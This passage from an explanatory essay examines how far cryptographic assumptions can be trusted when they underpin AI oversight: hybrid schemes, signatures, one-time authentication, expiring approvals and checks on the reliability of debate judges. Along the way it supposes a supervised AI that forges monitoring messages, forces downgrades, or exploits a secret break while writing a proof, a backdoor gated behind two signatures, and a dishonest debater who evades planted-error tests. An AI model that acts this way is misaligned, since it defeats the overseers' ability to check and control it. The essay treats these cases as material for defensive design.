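If half of each scheme's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a mathematical advance that breaks both, then that advance has a 5% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, each scheme still has a 5.3% chance of failing on its own, which brings its total risk to 10%, and the chance that both fail separately is about 0.3%. The combined risk is therefore about 5.3%, so adding the second scheme roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of ten. A third scheme with the same weakness would lower the risk only to about 5.0%.

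*Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (Brown, 2021) likewise concludes that most of the benefit comes from independence between attacks. It estimates that layering is worth the extra overhead for highly sensitive data. But independence is hard to find. Nearly all public-key schemes come from two families, one built on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and codes. A large quantum computer would break most of the first family at once. An AI system much better at mathematics than people could threaten both.

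When an argument needs all of its assumptions to hold, each extra assumption is another way for it to fail. Obfuscation built from several assumptions has this problem. With four assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. The shared cause described above would raise this to about 77%, because the failures would tend to happen together. A designer should therefore prefer diverse assumptions when any one of them is enough, but avoid adding new ones when the argument needs them all.

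A common hybrid scheme for agreeing on keys combines elliptic curves with ML-KEM. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog compared the elliptic-curve part to a seatbelt, because it adds little overhead and limits the damage if ML-KEM, the newer lattice method, fails. If the weaknesses announced in December turn out to affect elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve part will be much less reassuring, though still better than nothing until someone has a practical attack on it.

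### When nobody names the broken scheme

A secret break of one scheme can reduce confidence in others that are secure. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, imagines an attacker who proves she has broken at least one scheme on a list without revealing which. Existing cryptographic methods would let her do this anonymously.

Suppose the list has three schemes, and before the announcement each had an independent 2% chance of having been broken. The chance that at least one had been broken was 5.9%. After Jenny's proof, the chance that any particular scheme has been broken is 2 divided by 5.9, or about 34%. Users of each scheme now face 17 times the risk they thought they did, although two of the schemes are probably fine.

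OpenAI and Anthropic's statement in December had a similar effect, though the companies had no such hostile aim. They cleared the post-quantum standards but didn't say which older method was weak, so users had to guess. An announced weakness may be mild, so the chance of a usable attack rises by less than in Wikström's example.

Hybrids that require an attacker to break two of Jenny's three schemes would help here too. Assuming independence, the chance that both had been broken would be only about 0.7% after her announcement. Wikström points out that she could still undermine confidence in the hybrid. If she had secretly broken only the third scheme, she could prove that she had broken the first or the third, and then prove that she had broken the second or the third. Both statements would be true, though anyone who compared them would suspect that she had broken the third.

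This matters when a signature has to persuade somebody else. A company might have good private reasons to trust its watermark, but a court or regulator that has heard about Jenny's announcement may not accept a watermarked memo as evidence. Wikström notes that using a signature as evidence requires both a proof of security and other people's belief in the assumption.

### Weaker assumptions and larger margins

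One way to shrink the discount is to rely on fewer conjectures. A signature scheme built only from a hash function needs no conjectures about lattices, factoring or elliptic curves, and almost every practical signature scheme already relies on a hash function to hash the message before signing it. But hash-based signatures are long. The smallest in SLH-DSA, the American hash-based standard, take 7,856 bytes. A server log can easily store that, but the publicly checkable watermark of Fairoze and colleagues would need about 503,000 tokens of text to hold one, more than three times as many as for ML-DSA and far more than a memo contains.

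Larger keys and more rounds are simple to add if the designer accepts the overhead. If attacks removed three bits of security a year, a scheme that started at 128 bits would be below 100 after ten years, while one that started at 256 would still be at 226. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and Goldwasser wants designers to choose sizes that allow for advances by AI. But longer keys did little to protect SIDH, because the attack recovered the secret one small step at a time.

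Designers have often given up safety margin for speed. Bernstein (2024) describes a 1976 workshop at which Whitfield Diffie proposed a longer key for DES. Representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola objected, partly because the change might delay manufacturing by a year or two. DES kept its 56-bit key and remained a standard until 2005. When choosing a replacement, NIST rated Serpent's security margin "high" and Rijndael's "adequate", but chose Rijndael as AES. Its only complaint about Serpent was performance. NIST later postponed a decision on the lattice scheme FrodoKEM partly because it was slow, although Bernstein calculates that each side needed only about a millisecond of computing per key exchange.

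Oversight usually has less need for speed. A company that signs an AI agent's daily log, or encrypts its plans for testing the agent, can easily spare a millisecond, so it should be able to use FrodoKEM or a cipher with twice the usual number of rounds, even if a busy web server can't. But some applications can't accommodate larger sizes. Pseudorandom codes for watermarking, for example, would need impossibly long responses to reach even 128 bits of security against removal.

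A trainer hiding a backdoor can use all these methods too. For example, a model could require two signatures from unrelated schemes before its backdoor activated, as long as the input had room for both.

### Removing the assumption

Some cryptographic tasks don't need a hardness conjecture. Naor lists encryption with a key that is as long as the message and used only once, authentication with a one-time key, and joint computation by parties who have private lines, when most of them are honest.

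One-time authentication suits some monitoring systems. Suppose a sensor and a control room share two secret numbers, a = 7 and b = 20, and do all arithmetic modulo 101. To send the message 5, the sensor attaches the tag 7 × 5 + 20 = 55. An AI that intercepts the message and tag learns that 5a + b = 55, but all 101 values of a are still possible. If it wants to change the message to 6, the correct tag is 55 + a, so its guess has one chance in 101 of being right. With a prime modulus near 2¹²⁸, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no algorithm can improve on it.

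For a longer message, the sensor splits the message into blocks, multiplies them by successive powers of a, sums the results, and adds b. With a million blocks, the chance of a successful forgery is still below about 3 × 10⁻³³. A fresh pair of secrets takes 32 bytes, so keys for a billion messages would take 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

In practice, someone has to deliver the keys and keep the AI away from them, and both sides must destroy each pair after using it. The method can't settle disputes, because the control room has the same secrets as the sensor and could have produced the tag itself. A company that needs to convince an outsider still needs a digital signature. An overseer can check answers with the sum-check protocol or the slower version of the scheme by Chen and colleagues, both of which have statistical soundness.

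### Approvals that nobody can take back

The standard answer to broken cryptography is to make its components replaceable. At a workshop reported by the National Academies, Matthew Green gave examples of how the ability to switch algorithms had saved TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, but he also described drawbacks. Attacks published in 2015 illustrate one. Many servers still supported deliberately weak keys from the 1990s, and an attacker who controlled the network could trick them and some browsers into using those keys. An overseer who replaces a scheme should therefore remove the old one completely, especially if the supervised AI can influence which one the system uses.

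Replacement only protects what happens afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the overseer used the cryptography for.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights after a verifier accepts a succinct argument that the model passed certain tests. The hash function has to be collision-resistant only on the day of the proof, so an attack discovered later doesn't matter. But if the AI that wrote the proof already had a secret attack, the proof gave no assurance, and switching to a new hash function won't undo the release. With a break rate of 10% a year and attacks that stay secret for two years, the chance that the AI had such an attack is about 18%. Irreversible decisions like this one justify the extra work of statistical soundness.

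Encrypted secrets need protection for much longer. If an overseer sends encrypted test questions over a network whose traffic an AI can record, the encryption has to hold until the questions no longer matter, perhaps through several generations of AI systems. Brown finds diverse layers especially helpful in this situation, because future attackers will have had more time to look for attacks.

Signed records fall in between. Before an old signature scheme fails, the company can re-sign its whole archive with a new one. Later forgeries made with the old scheme will then lack the new signature. This works if the company hears about the attack in time, and re-signing on a fixed schedule makes it less dependent on that warning.

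An overseer can also make approvals expire. If an AI agent's permission to use a payment system lasts three months, the company is exposed to three months of new discoveries before someone has to review the evidence again. Forty three-month permissions in a row still add up to ten years of exposure, but each renewal is a chance to use a newer scheme or to stop.

### Ordinary failures

The second factor in the estimate, whether the real system matches the one in the proof, can easily be the smaller of the two. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth pairing. Two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and then display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. His proof assumed that the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but real devices calculated it from the x-coordinates alone.

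Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attack that replaced both y-coordinates with zero. The numbers on the two screens still matched, and a quarter of the time the devices ended up with a key the attacker knew. The attack didn't require any progress on elliptic-curve logarithms.

Running many copies of an AI system creates another mismatch, because many classic security definitions consider one user with one key. If an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each key, and a company has 10,000 agents with a key each, the attack has about a 1% chance of breaking at least one key.

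Suppose an overseer judges that an assumption has a 97% chance of lasting for the year it is needed, the software has a 90% chance of matching the proof, and the human judge has an 80% chance of being reliable enough. If each figure takes the earlier ones as given, the argument has about a 70% chance of working. Replacing the assumption with a proven result would raise that only to 72%, while improving the judge to 90% would raise it to 79%. Replacing the assumption matters more if the overseer needs it to last ten years and its break rate is 10% a year. The argument then has about a 26% chance of working, and replacing the assumption would raise that to 72%, while improving the judge would raise it only to 30%.

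For well-studied schemes over short periods, the software and the judge usually deserve attention before the hardness assumption. This doesn't apply to young or highly structured assumptions that have to last for many years.

Human reliability is easier to measure than hardness. Naor suggested that designers state falsifiable assumptions about what users can do and prove security from those. For a debate judge, such an assumption might be that the judge misses fewer than 1% of false steps. The overseer can test this by planting errors. If the judge catches 300 in a row, a miss rate above 1% is unlikely, since a judge who missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. This test covers only the kinds of error the overseer thought to plant, and a dishonest debater may have learned to make others.
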